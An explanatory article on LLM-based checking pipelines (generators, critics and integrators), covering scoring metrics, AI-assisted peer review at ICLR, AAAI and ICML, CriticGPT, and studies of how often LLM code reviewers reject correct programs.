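# Using LLM critics and integrators to verify code, proofs and experiments

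## Generators, critics and integrators, and how a checker is scored

Researchers now use large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to write code, prove theorems, run experiments and draft papers. They also use them to check that work, because output has grown faster than checking. In *AI for Auto-Research*, Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe systems that produce a complete research paper for about $15, and argue that AI can often generate plausible results faster than it can verify them.

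A checking pipeline combines three roles. The *generator*, which can be a person, produces the *artifact* to be checked, such as a program, a proof, a results file or a whole paper. A *critic* reads the artifact and reports faults or gives a verdict. An *integrator* merges several critiques, drops some, and then revises the artifact or issues the final verdict. Some papers call the critic a verifier, reviewer or judge, and the integrator an aggregator, reviser or meta-reviewer. OpenAI's CriticGPT, which comments on code, is only a critic, while Google DeepMind's Aletheia, which works on research mathematics, has a generator, a verifier and a reviser. One model can fill several roles under different instructions. *Natural Language Processing* (2026), a practical course text, warns that adding processes does not automatically improve the reasoning.

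### One artifact through the pipeline

Suppose a researcher asks a model for a short Python function that takes repeated measurements and returns their mean and its standard error, the usual measure of how uncertain a mean is. The draft runs, but for the measurements 2, 4 and 6 it returns a mean of 4 and a standard error of 0.94, when the standard error should be 1.15. The draft divides the sum of the squared deviations by three, the number of measurements, but the formula for a sample divides by one fewer.

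Two critics read the draft, and both report that the divisor is wrong. One also reports that the function crashes on an empty list, and wrongly claims that the last step should divide by the number of measurements instead of its square root. The integrator merges the two reports of the divisor, removes the false claim and sends two instructions to the generator, which corrects the formula and adds a test for empty lists.

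A second check then reveals that the corrected formula divides by zero when given a single measurement, whereas the draft returned 0. The critique was sound and the revision followed it faithfully, but the change introduced a new fault that a pipeline ending at the revision would have missed.

Working systems follow this loop with their own stopping rules. In *SciDER* (2026), an agent system for data-driven research, the critic returns "pass" or "revise" with written repair instructions. A human expert reviews the critic's claims, or another model does so in unattended runs, and the loop ends on a pass or after two retries by default. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) has two GPT-5 critics vote on each piece of work, then a smaller model condenses their objections into one set of feedback. If objections remain after two rounds, the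 system marks the subtask as failed.

### Why split checking from generating

Checking an answer can be easier than producing one. Filling in a Sudoku grid takes search, while checking a full grid takes one pass over its rows, columns and boxes. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues that anyone with a checker can build a generator by proposing candidates and testing each, so generating is harder than checking only by the amount of search required. The P versus NP question is whether that search can be avoided in general. The argument weakens when the check is only an approximate judgement of quality. Selecting the outputs that score highest on such a check raises average quality but guarantees nothing about any single output.

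There is some direct evidence for mathematics. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had three leading models of that year judge their own olympiad solutions step by step. On most problems, the share of steps a model judged correctly was higher than the share it had got right when writing. However, this comparison favors lenient critics. A critic that calls every step correct scores exactly the share of steps that are correct, so only the margin above that share counts as skill, and the weaker models in the study accepted nearly every step. The advantage of checking over writing may disappear outside mathematics. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites one study that found no such advantage on factual questions, which it attributes to how well the models already covered those facts. It also cites a study that found tasks where models produce better than they check.

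The other reason for the split is that a fresh reviewer may catch errors the author missed. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models correct an error in text presented as someone else's but leave the same error in their own output. Across 14 open models, this shortfall averaged 64.5%, according to the summary by Song (2026) in *Cross-Context Review*. Song's own experiment is less encouraging. He planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text and had Claude Opus 4.6 review the pieces under four conditions. A review in a new session, with only the artifact in view, clearly beat a second review in the old session but did not clearly beat a single review there. Every condition missed more than 70% of the errors.

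### Opinion, tools and mechanical checks

Critics differ in how much their verdicts depend on a model's opinion. Some are models that only read the artifact and answer. Others are models that run tools first, which may execute the code, query a database or call a computer algebra system. Mechanical checks are at the other end of the range, because no model affects the verdict. Examples are a test suite and the kernel of a proof assistant, which is the small program inside a system such as Lean that checks every step of a formal proof.

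Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, rank checks by whether a pass implies that the claim is true and by how hard it is for a false claim to pass. They rank proof kernels highest and a model's own judgement lowest. But a kernel certifies only the formal statement and does not check whether that statement means what the mathematician intended. For checks ranked below kernels, Yin (2026) argues in *Grading the Graders* that a second model's answer comes from outside the first model but is not independent evidence if the same kind of process produces errors in both.

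How much tools help a critic depends on how well the model interprets their output. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested checkers that look for fabricated citations. With access to bibliographic databases, GPT-5.1 caught 97% of the fabrications, up from 84%, but it also flagged 48% of the genuine references, up from 41%. The model tended to flag a reference when any one database had no match, even though each of those databases lacks some real papers.

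Mechanical checks cover only what someone wrote them to cover. In *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research*, Zhou (2026) planted 65 defects in the analysis code of an X-ray astronomy system. An automatic gate of tests and scans stopped 18, and a critic from a different provider than the model that writes the system's code stopped 46 of the remaining 47. The gate stopped all four planted wrong results that came with a test exposing the error. It stopped none of the 15 whose test missed the error, and the critic stopped all 15. Many pipelines therefore combine mechanical checks with LLM reviewers. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) describe SKEPTHICAL, a paper reviewer they built in which two models write independent reports and a third merges them, while separate modules test equations with computer algebra and numbers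 by running code.

### What the score measures

Scoring a checker requires a standard of correctness for the work it checks. Code is correct if it meets its specification on every permitted input, not merely if it runs without an error. A proof is correct if every step follows from what came before and is adequately justified. An experiment is correct if the reported numbers come from running the described procedure on the described data, and the procedure tests the claim.

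The *ground truth* is the independently established answer to whether, and where, an artifact is wrong. Evaluators get it by planting errors themselves, by using problems with known answers, or by paying experts, as with the benchmark of Pandit and colleagues, whose 1,860 graded steps took over 500 hours of human work. The ground truth can still be wrong. Zhou also submitted 69 changes with no planted defect, and the critic rejected 40 of them. These count as false alarms, but most of the objections were about real weaknesses in the code or its tests.

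Against the ground truth, three numbers describe a critic:

- *Recall* is the share of real errors that the critic finds. The rest is its *miss rate*.
- *Precision* is the share of the critic's reported errors that are real.
- The *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct artifacts that the critic calls wrong.

Published figures are easy to misread because papers differ on which outcome they call "positive". In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), the "false-positive rate" is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, which is a miss rate in the terms above. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) calls the same error a false negative. Zubeldia and colleagues use "false-positive rate" for the share of flags that are false, which is one minus precision.

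It also matters whether a false-alarm rate is measured per step or per proof. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calculates that with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per step, a correct 60-step proof passes 94% of the time. At 1% per step, the same calculation gives about 55%. A critic can also reject a flawed artifact for the wrong reason. Zhou's critic stopped 46 defective artifacts, 44 of them for the planted fault.

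### Two worked examples

If 10% of 1,000 artifacts are flawed, a critic with 90% recall and a 20% false-alarm rate flags 90 of the 100 flawed artifacts and 180 of the 900 sound ones. Only a third of its 270 flags are correct. Its passes are far more reliable, since only 10 of the 730 artifacts it passes, about 1.4%, are flawed.

Suppose only 5% of 1,000 candidate proofs of a hard theorem are correct. If the critic accepts 90% of the correct proofs and 15% of the wrong ones, it accepts 45 correct proofs and about 143 wrong ones, so about 24% of the accepted proofs are correct.

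| | Artifacts, 10% flawed | Proofs, 95% flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed and flagged | 90 | about 807 |
| Flawed and passed | 10 | about 143 |
| Correct and flagged | 180 | 5 |
| Correct and passed | 720 | 45 |
| Flags that are right | 33% | 99% |
| Passes that are right | 98.6% | 24% |
| Accuracy | 81% | 85% |
| Accuracy of one fixed verdict | 90% (pass all) | 95% (reject all) |

The proofs critic is at least as good as the first critic, with a recall of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Most of the difference in how reliable their passes are comes from the set of proofs it was given. If the first critic checked the same proofs, its passes would be right about 30% of the time, down from 98.6%.

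Working in odds gives these results directly. A flag multiplies the odds that an artifact is flawed by recall divided by the false-alarm rate. In the first example, the odds are 1 to 9 and the multiplier is 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, which gives 1 to 2, a precision of one third. A pass multiplies the odds by the miss rate divided by the share of correct artifacts that pass, here 0.1/0.8, which turns 1 to 9 into 1 to 72. A second critic's flag multiplies the odds again only if the two critics err independently, and models often miss the same errors.

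When fabricated references are rare, most of a citation checker's flags can be wrong. Kim and colleagues take 2% as a realistic share of fabricated references. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best independent checker in their test, flags just 5% of genuine references, but with 2% fabricated, only about 16% of its flags are correct. DeepSeek-V3.2 catches 91% of the fabrications, nearly twice as many as Gemini, but it also flags 70% of genuine references, so fewer than one in 35 of its flags is correct.

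The bottom rows of the table show why not to trust a single accuracy figure. In both examples, a program that gave every artifact the same verdict without reading any would beat the critic on accuracy. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, propose averaging the critic's success rate on flawed items with its success rate on correct ones, which removes the influence of the mix. This is a sensible way to compare critics, but it doesn't show how far to trust a verdict. The two critics above score 85% and 87.5%, and it is the higher-scoring critic whose acceptances are mostly wrong. To judge how far to trust a verdict, a user needs the critic's recall, its false-alarm rate and an estimate of how much of the incoming work is flawed.

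Whether missed violations or false flags matter more depends on what happens after the verdict. Collot and colleagues compare two judges on 1,000 items, 83 of them violations. Judge A finds 63 violations and raises 133 false flags; judge B finds 47 and raises 69. B has the higher plain accuracy, but A has the higher balanced accuracy. A catches 16 more violations than B and raises 64 more false flags, which is a good trade if each flag takes a minute of someone's time and a missed violation leads to a lawsuit.

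When a critic's flags go back to the generator, false ones can lead it to replace correct answers with wrong ones. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) reports a pilot on 100 olympiad problems, 52 of which the generator had solved before review. When the generator reviewed its own answers, it caught 85% of the wrong ones but also rejected 35% of the correct ones. A critic from another model family caught 56% of the wrong answers and rejected only one correct answer. The generator finished with 64 problems right using that critic's critiques and 58 using its own, though the gain from self-review could be due to chance. The false rejections in self-review did less harm than they could have because the generator usually kept its answer when told that a correct one was wrong. In the three cases where it changed the answer, the new one was wrong.

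## Pipelines that check and write peer reviews

Machine learning conferences have run some of the largest real-world tests of pipelines that check or write peer reviews. Submissions have grown so fast that organizers struggle to find enough experienced reviewers, and two conferences responded by running language models on thousands of live submissions. The International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025 (ICLR 2025) used a pipeline to check reviews that people had written, and tested it in a randomized trial. The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI-26) used a pipeline to write reviews, and its team evaluated the pipeline with a survey and *seeded errors*, which are errors planted to measure recall.

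### The Review Feedback Agent at ICLR 2025

Authors often complain about reviews that call a paper "not novel" without explaining why. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues built the Review Feedback Agent to reduce such comments (*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, 2025). It checks human reviews for vague or unjustified criticism, questions that the paper already answers, and unprofessional remarks, but does not look for new faults in the paper. The reviewer decides whether to revise the review.

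Every stage uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from mid-2024. The input is the text of the paper and the written parts of the review, without the reviewer's scores. Five model calls follow, two of them by the actors:

1. Two *actors* read the paper and the review in parallel, with the same prompt. Each lists the comments that need work and suggests an improvement to each. The prompt tells them to ignore typos and scores, and to say that the paper already answers a question only if they are certain and can quote the passage exactly.
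2. An *aggregator* receives both lists along with the paper and the review. Where the lists overlap, it keeps the better suggestion. It drops a suggestion that appears in only one list unless that suggestion is essential.
3. A *critic* receives the merged list, the paper and the review. It checks every quotation and factual claim against the paper, and corrects or deletes the wrong ones. It also deletes suggestions that are trivial or that only praise the reviewer.
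4. A *formatter* receives only the list. It deletes anything that still contains no suggestion and sets out the rest as pairs of comment and feedback.

The role names differ from the usual ones. The "actors" serve as critics, the "aggregator" is an integrator, and the "critic" stage checks the other models' critiques.

The feedback must then pass four automated tests, which also use language models, before the reviewer sees it. The tests check that it does more than praise the reviewer, addresses the reviewer and not the paper's authors, adds something to the original comment, and is correctly formatted. If the feedback fails any test, the whole pipeline runs again. After a second failure, the reviewer receives no feedback.

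These tests cover the form of the feedback. Only the third stage is meant to check whether the feedback is right about the paper, so a confident misreading that it misses would probably pass all four tests. The developers had refined the prompts on 50 poor reviews from the previous year until the feedback on all 50 passed. Over 96% of the feedback on live reviews passed.

### What the trial found

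Before reviewing began, the team randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews would receive feedback. The pipeline ran an hour after a reviewer submitted a review. It took about a minute and cost about 50 cents per review. Only the reviewer and the program chairs, who run the conference, could see the feedback, and the reviewer was free to ignore it.

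The trial covered 44,831 reviews, of which 22,467 were randomly selected for feedback. The pipeline sent feedback on 18,946 of these, found nothing to improve in 2,692, and withheld feedback on the other 829 because the feedback had failed the tests twice. Among reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% then changed their text, compared with 9.4% in the control group.

The first of those two percentages leaves out the selected reviews that needed no feedback, so the two do not cover quite the same kinds of review. Even if none of the omitted reviews changed, 22.4% of all the selected reviews did. That is more than twice the control group's rate, so the feedback clearly caused many of the revisions.

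The team had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare the old and new versions of the reviews. It counted 12,222 suggestions as adopted, which is two thirds of those sent to reviewers who revised their text but less than a fifth of the 69,836 sent overall.

Reviewers who adopted the feedback used it in different ways. One had criticized a paper for not going beyond image classification. The pipeline suggested two questions for the authors, and the reviewer copied both into the review word for word. Another had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of open models. The feedback pointed to results for Llama 2 in the paper, and the reviewer then asked about Llama 3 on a particular dataset. This removed a question the paper had already answered but gave the authors a new request.

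Two AI researchers compared the quality of the old and new versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the new version 89% of the time. Thakkar and colleagues had picked these reviews from those whose reviewers received three or four suggestions and adopted more than 60% of them. The figure therefore applies to reviewers who made good use of the feedback, a minority of those who received it. The researchers may also have preferred the new versions partly because they were longer. Reviews that changed after feedback grew by 80 words on average, and Thakkar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who rated reviews were highly susceptible to length bias.

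The effects on scores and decisions were small:

| | Control | Selected for feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who edited a score before the authors replied | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Reviewers who edited a score during the discussion with authors | 30.6% | 31.7% |
| Average length of the authors' replies | 807 words | 855 words |
| Average length of the reviewers' answers | 110 words | 116 words |
| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% |

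The average change in scores did not differ between the groups, and the difference in acceptance could easily be due to chance.

The trial is good evidence that reviewers changed their text and that discussions became slightly longer. It does not show that the reviews became more correct, because nobody compared their claims with an independent account of what was wrong with each paper. The pipeline also rarely commented on reviewers' misunderstandings of the paper, the fault most closely tied to correctness. Thakkar and colleagues attribute this to their rule that the model had to be certain and supply an exact quotation.

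### The AAAI-26 review system

At AAAI-26, each of the 22,977 main-track papers that entered full review received one AI-written review, labelled as such, and at least two human reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026) describes the system that wrote the AI reviews. These contained no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewer. The system produced all of them in less than a day, for under $1 per paper.

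The system first converts the PDF into text with marked-up equations and tables, because early trials with the PDF alone led to reviews that misread both. GPT-5 then examines the paper in five stages:

- *Story* covers how the paper frames its problem, and whether the evidence supports its main claim.
- *Presentation* covers organization and clarity.
- *Evaluations* covers datasets, statistics and baselines, which are the existing methods that a paper compares itself with. The model can run Python code at this stage.
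- *Correctness* covers equations, proofs, algorithms, figures and tables, again with the option of running code.
- *Significance* compares the paper with related work, which the model finds by searching the web. Its instructions tell it to disregard preprints.

Each stage also receives the prompts and results of all earlier stages. GPT-5, which also produces the findings in those stages, then combines them into a first draft, checks the draft against the paper for unsupported claims, factual errors and incomplete citations, and writes the final review.

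A smaller model, o4-mini, then checked every finished review for offensive language, signs of bias, missing sections and anything that revealed who the authors were. People inspected the reviews it flagged. This check exposed several papers that broke the conference's anonymity rules. But o4-mini never saw the papers, so it could not tell whether the reviews were accurate.

The team checked for invented references separately. A commercial tool confirmed 1,346 of the 1,356 citations in 100 sampled reviews. People looked up the other ten and found one mistake, a real paper listed under the wrong venue.

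### What participants thought of the AI reviews

In 5,834 questionnaires, each about a single human or AI review, authors and program committee members rated their agreement with statements on a scale from −2 to 2. The AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria. Their largest lead, 0.67 points, was for accurately identifying technical errors. They also led by 0.61 for raising points the respondent had not considered, by about half a point each for suggestions on presentation and research design, and by 0.48 for thoroughness.

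They did worse on the other three criteria. Respondents found them more likely to overemphasize minor issues (by 0.38 points), contain technical errors of their own (0.22), and make wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). The two results on technical errors are compatible because a review that makes more technical claims can find more real faults and also be wrong more often, which means higher recall but somewhat lower precision.

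Overall, 53.9% of respondents judged the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, but 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said that it had changed their view of the paper. Among authors, 34.4% agreed that it raised important points missing from the human reviews, and 37.6% disagreed.

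In the written comments, respondents most often complained of poor judgement of a paper's novelty and significance. They also complained of nitpicking, excessive length and misreadings. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026), a later comparison, points to a similar weakness. It had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 rate 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, split equally between rejected papers, papers accepted as posters, and papers accepted as talks, which the conference reserves for a select few. All three models rated accepted papers above rejected ones but, unlike the human reviewers, none rated the talks significantly above the posters. Part of the human reviewers' advantage is built in, because the conference used their ratings when it made its decisions.

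The AAAI survey measures opinion, and it has two weaknesses as a comparison of AI and human reviews. Respondents were volunteers who knew which reviews came from the AI. The overall averages also mix different groups, since authors filled in 65% of the questionnaires about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. Authors reported larger gaps between AI and human reviews than committee members did. They may well rate a review more kindly when it comes without a score.

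### What the system caught

To measure recall directly, Biswas and colleagues took 120 papers from the previous year's conference and had GPT-5.4 insert 783 errors, one per copy of a paper. They ran the full system on every copy, and also a baseline in which the model wrote a review from a single prompt. A language model judged whether each review had caught the error. It counted a catch only if the review explicitly identified the error and the judge could point to the relevant excerpt. (Other teams have built similar tests, such as the inserted contradictions of Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*.)

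| Type of error | Number | Single prompt | Matching stage alone | Final review | Sampled errors that both human checkers upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35% | 67% | 67% | 5 of 6 |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 52% | 57% | 3 of 7 |
| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 67% | 75% | 5 of 8 |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 69% | 76% | 6 of 7 |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 53% | 45% | 3 of 7 |
| All | 783 | 43% | 61% | 64% | 22 of 35 |

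The full system beat the single prompt on every type of error, with the largest gain on story errors, but it still missed 36% of all errors. Correctness errors, such as a faulty equation, were the easiest type even for the single prompt, and the stages helped less with them than with story or significance errors.

Significance is the only row in which the final review reported fewer errors than the previous stage had caught, 69 of 154 compared with 82. The final review therefore omitted at least 13 errors that a critic had found. This looks like a failure of integration, but it could also be partly good judgement, because many of the seeded errors may not have deserved a mention. Two people independently inspected 35 of the 783 seeded errors. They agreed that a reviewer should report 22 and that 9 were too minor, and they disagreed about the other 4. Of the 7 significance errors they inspected,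 they agreed that only 3 should be reported. The sample is too small to correct the percentages in the table, but it is a reason to trust the presentation and significance rows less than the others.

The full system makes eight passes over a paper and can run code in two of its stages, while the single-prompt baseline makes one pass, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from splitting the review into topics and how much from the extra computation and tools. The error types also have the same names as the system's five stages, so the benchmark tests the system on the kinds of fault it is prompted to look for.

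Most importantly, the benchmark measures only recall. A review that lists thirty weaknesses is more likely to include the seeded one than a review that lists five, and it isn't penalized for false or trivial ones. The survey suggests that this was a real problem, since respondents found the AI reviews more prone to nitpicking and technical mistakes.

### Filtering and adding

The two pipelines differ most in what happens after the first critic comments. In the ICLR pipeline, nearly every later stage removes material, and the stage called "critic" may add a point only if the earlier stages obviously missed something important. This suits a tool that sends unsolicited advice to volunteer reviewers, because a bad suggestion annoys them, while a missed one leaves the review no worse. It also lowers recall, which the trial did not measure. Nobody counted the vague comments that the actors overlooked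 or the good suggestions that later stages deleted.

Each of the five stages in the AAAI system adds findings, and the main filter is the self-critique at the end. That step checks for unsupported or wrong claims, so accurate but trivial criticisms can pass through. One would expect this design to produce long reviews full of minor points. A filter for importance might shorten them, but the model would need to judge which faults matter, and participants named that judgement as the system's main weakness.

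The ICLR and AAAI systems also divide the work among critics differently. ICLR's two actors use the same model and prompt, so their lists differ only because the model's output varies from run to run. Suppose each actor catches 60% of the vague comments in a review. Together they catch 84% if their misses are independent, but only 60% if they always miss the same comments. The true figure is probably somewhere between, and Thakkar and colleagues do not report it. AAAI's stages look for different things, and each stage was better than the other four at catching its own type of error. That is some evidence for giving critics separate jobs, but not for running them in sequence, which lets a later stage build on earlier findings but also inherit earlier mistakes.

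Neither team published a test of its design against the alternative. Thakkar and colleagues say only that a single model call was not enough to produce good feedback in the right format. It would be useful to know how the AAAI stages perform in parallel, without access to each other's results, and how much the ICLR feedback changes without the third stage.

### Later deployments in 2026

In January 2026, Google offered its Paper Assistant Tool to authors about to submit to the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The tool divides a paper into sections, comments on each, and returns its feedback only to the authors, in about half an hour. It processed about 4,500 papers. *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, reports 869 responses to a survey of participating authors. Of the respondents whose papers contained theory,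 35.4% said the tool had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Of those with experimental results, 31% said the feedback had led them to run new experiments.

These answers are more informative than ratings of helpfulness because they describe what authors did. However, the responses cover at most a fifth of the papers, and authors who benefited from the tool may have been more likely to reply. The survey had no control group, and the published results do not include the number of reported faults that were false.

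ICML 2026 also ran a randomized experiment, which tested policies on reviewers' use of language models rather than a review pipeline. One policy banned the models. The other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their writing, but not to judge the paper. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,686 papers that the organizers had randomly moved to the ban with 15,191 that stayed under the permissive policy. The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of those under the permissive policy, and the average scores were almost identical. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer. The area chairs who oversaw the reviewing rated them 0.08 points higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, and adjusting for length halved that difference.

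The experiment tested what happens when a conference announces a rule, so it provides little evidence about whether a model's help with judging makes a difference to reviews. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted to using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted to at least one forbidden use. A commercial detector classified 52% of sampled reviews of papers under the ban as human-written, against 37% under the permissive policy. Such detectors make mistakes, but the gap suggests that the policies changed behavior, though by much less than their wording implies.

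Outside conferences, King and Worthington (2026) make the strongest claim for AI reviewers so far in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. They report that AI-written reviews beat reviews by well-paid experts on every measure they could construct, even though editors and authors had judged the human reviews unusually good. They also cite two comparisons on journal manuscripts, with conflicting results. On 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. At a cardiology journal, two editors scored reviews of 40 manuscripts without being told which were AI-written, and rated the AI-written ones higher than the human ones on five of seven criteria.

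NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, designed an experiment for 2026 in which participating reviewers work without help on some papers, with open-ended help from a model on others, and with structured help on the rest. Area chairs assess the reviews without knowing what help, if any, the reviewer had. AAAI is continuing its pilot for the 2027 conference with a revised system, and reviewers can see the AI review only after they have submitted their own.

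## Checking code

Critics of code are easier to evaluate than critics of papers, because running a program often shows whether it is correct. OpenAI built an early code critic, CriticGPT, to help the contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI uses their ratings to train the model through reinforcement learning from human feedback, so training may reward bugs that the contractors overlook.

### CriticGPT

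To train the critic in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. They also tested each bug on an existing critic, aiming for bugs that it would miss in at least one of three attempts. This gave the team difficult bugs whose locations it knew.

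The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one consisting of the contractor's own descriptions. The contractor rated each critique on whether it caught the inserted bug, whether it omitted other serious problems, whether it contained invented bugs or trivial complaints, and how helpful it was overall. The team trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict the overall ratings, and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse. The team suspects this was because contractors agreed less about which critique was better when they had no known bug to look for.

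Contractors in blind comparisons preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code where ChatGPT had made its own mistakes, and over 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. But they wrote shorter reviews than the models and sometimes didn't know the libraries involved, and McAleese and colleagues accept that better reviewers surely exist.

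CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, much more often than people did. Longer critiques reported more real bugs and more invented ones. The team could adjust the balance by generating many candidate critiques and giving longer ones a bonus when choosing among them, but did not know which balance was best.

Contractors who worked with CriticGPT reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT did alone, and caught about as many real ones. They edited its draft critique, often deleting comments but less often adding their own, so in effect they were integrators who raised precision by removing false claims. They still reported more nonexistent bugs than contractors who worked without the model.

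Later studies usually use general models as critics, with no special training for the job. Researchers score the critics' verdicts on programs already known to be correct or incorrect, instead of asking contractors which critique they prefer. Including correct programs lets researchers measure how often a critic rejects code that has no bugs. The main CriticGPT evaluations could not measure this because they used only code with known bugs.

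Current critics differ most in how often they reject correct code. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) cites a test in which twelve current models reviewed matched correct and buggy modules in Verilog, a language for designing chips. All but one model missed at most 3.5% of the buggy modules, but the share of correct modules they rejected ranged from 2% to 59%.

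A critic can read the code and compare it with the requirement, run the code, or write tests. Running the code shows what it does on particular inputs, but not what it should do. A test pairs an input with the output the requirement calls for, so the test may be wrong if the critic misunderstands the requirement.

### Correct programs that critics reject

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested how well LLMs judge code by reading it, without running it. They gave five models short Python functions from three public benchmarks, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, each in a correct and a buggy version, and asked whether the code met the written requirement. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for an explanation and a fix.

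The models rejected many correct programs, usually more under the longest prompt. GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct HumanEval programs when asked only for a verdict, 59% when it also had to explain, and 73% when it had to explain and fix. Its miss rate fell from 2.4% to zero. One exception was Mistral Small, which rejected fewer correct programs on all three benchmarks when asked to explain, but more when asked to fix them as well.

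Asking a model to describe and repair a fault probably led to wrong verdicts by suggesting that there was one. A model that answers straight away cannot have argued itself out of a correct verdict while explaining it, because the prompts asked for the verdict first.

Jin and Chen sorted the reasons models gave for rejecting correct code in 4,190 cases. In nearly half, the model claimed that the logic was faulty, often without naming an input on which the code would fail. In another 14%, it relied on a requirement that the task did not contain. In 13%, it claimed an error at a boundary, such as "less than" where "at most" was needed, and in 12% it misread the task. Models rarely complained about style or speed.

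One way to reduce false alarms is to run the critic's own fix. When a critic rejects a program, a filter tests both the original and the fixed version. It overturns the rejection if both pass and behave identically, or if only the original passes. If only the fixed version passes, the rejection stands. This cut the average false-alarm rate on HumanEval from 54.8% to 16.3%, and usually let through only a few more buggy programs. However, the filter used the benchmark's own tests, and anyone who already has a thorough test suite needs the critic's verdict much less.

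### A replication with a corrected answer key

In November 2026, Farrag repeated the experiment with the original prompts and programs, added Java translations of the HumanEval tasks, and used six newer models: GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen 3.8 Flash, MiMo V2.6 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash. Farrag also audited the benchmarks and found that many of their labels were unreliable.

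The MBPP tests that Jin and Chen released define their checks inside a function that is never called. Every program that loaded therefore passed, including 252 buggy ones. The 533 MBPP pairs cover only 91 different tasks, so one wrong label can count against a critic several times. More than half of the distinct buggy MBPP programs do not compile, mostly because of bad indentation, which critics are instructed to ignore. With the indentation restored, 28 of them match a program that is labeled correct and has no known defect.

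Some requirements are wrong too. One MBPP task asks for the smallest number whose factorial is a multiple of the input. According to its example, the answer for 5 is 4, but 4 factorial is 24, which is not a multiple of 5. The supposedly correct program similarly returns 6 for 7, although 6 factorial is 720, which is not a multiple of 7.

Farrag removed the programs whose labels failed stronger tests, then looked for inputs that would break the remaining programs labeled correct, concentrating on those that critics had rejected. The search found real defects in 79 programs. A systematic check of the rejected programs found 39 of these, and a critic had already named the defect in 29 of the 39. Many of the critics' apparent false alarms were therefore correct. Some of the defects are minor, since 22 of the 39 programs fail only at a numeric limit, such as the largest integer that Java can store.

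The table gives average results for the shortest and longest prompts. Farrag calculated the averages in the first row from Jin and Chen's results.

| | Correct programs rejected: verdict only | Correct programs rejected: explain and fix | Buggy programs accepted: verdict only | Buggy programs accepted: explain and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen, five models | 41.9% | 60.7% | 11.5% | 7.9% |
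| Farrag, same Python programs and scoring | 14.9% | 20.3% | 6.8% | 5.6% |
| Farrag, audited labels, with Java | 10.6% | 16.0% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Farrag, after the search for defects | 3.7% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

The false-alarm rates in the last row may be slightly too low, because the search was less likely to find defects in programs that every critic had accepted.

In both studies, asking critics for an explanation and a fix made them reject about 1.4 to 1.5 times as many correct programs and reduced misses only a little. The rate of wrong rejections rose for all six of Farrag's models, by 2.6 to 8.3 percentage points on the audited programs.

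The studies disagree about how common false alarms are. Bad labels explain only part of the difference. On the same programs with the same scoring, the newer models still rejected correct programs about a third as often as the older ones. The models, their settings and how they were accessed all changed between the studies, so Farrag could not isolate the cause, but better models are a plausible one. Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model that Farrag tested separately, rejected 3.8% of the audited correct programs under the longest prompt, compared with 18.6% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

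The explanations and fixes can be worth the extra false alarms. When one of Farrag's critics correctly rejected a buggy program, its fix passed the task's tests 93% of the time, or 85% on the two strictest test suites. Another model judged that 99.5% of the explanations identified the planted bug. Critics in Jin and Chen's study named the right category of bug in only 38% to 75% of cases, but that is a different test, since a critic can point to the faulty line and still misclassify the mistake.

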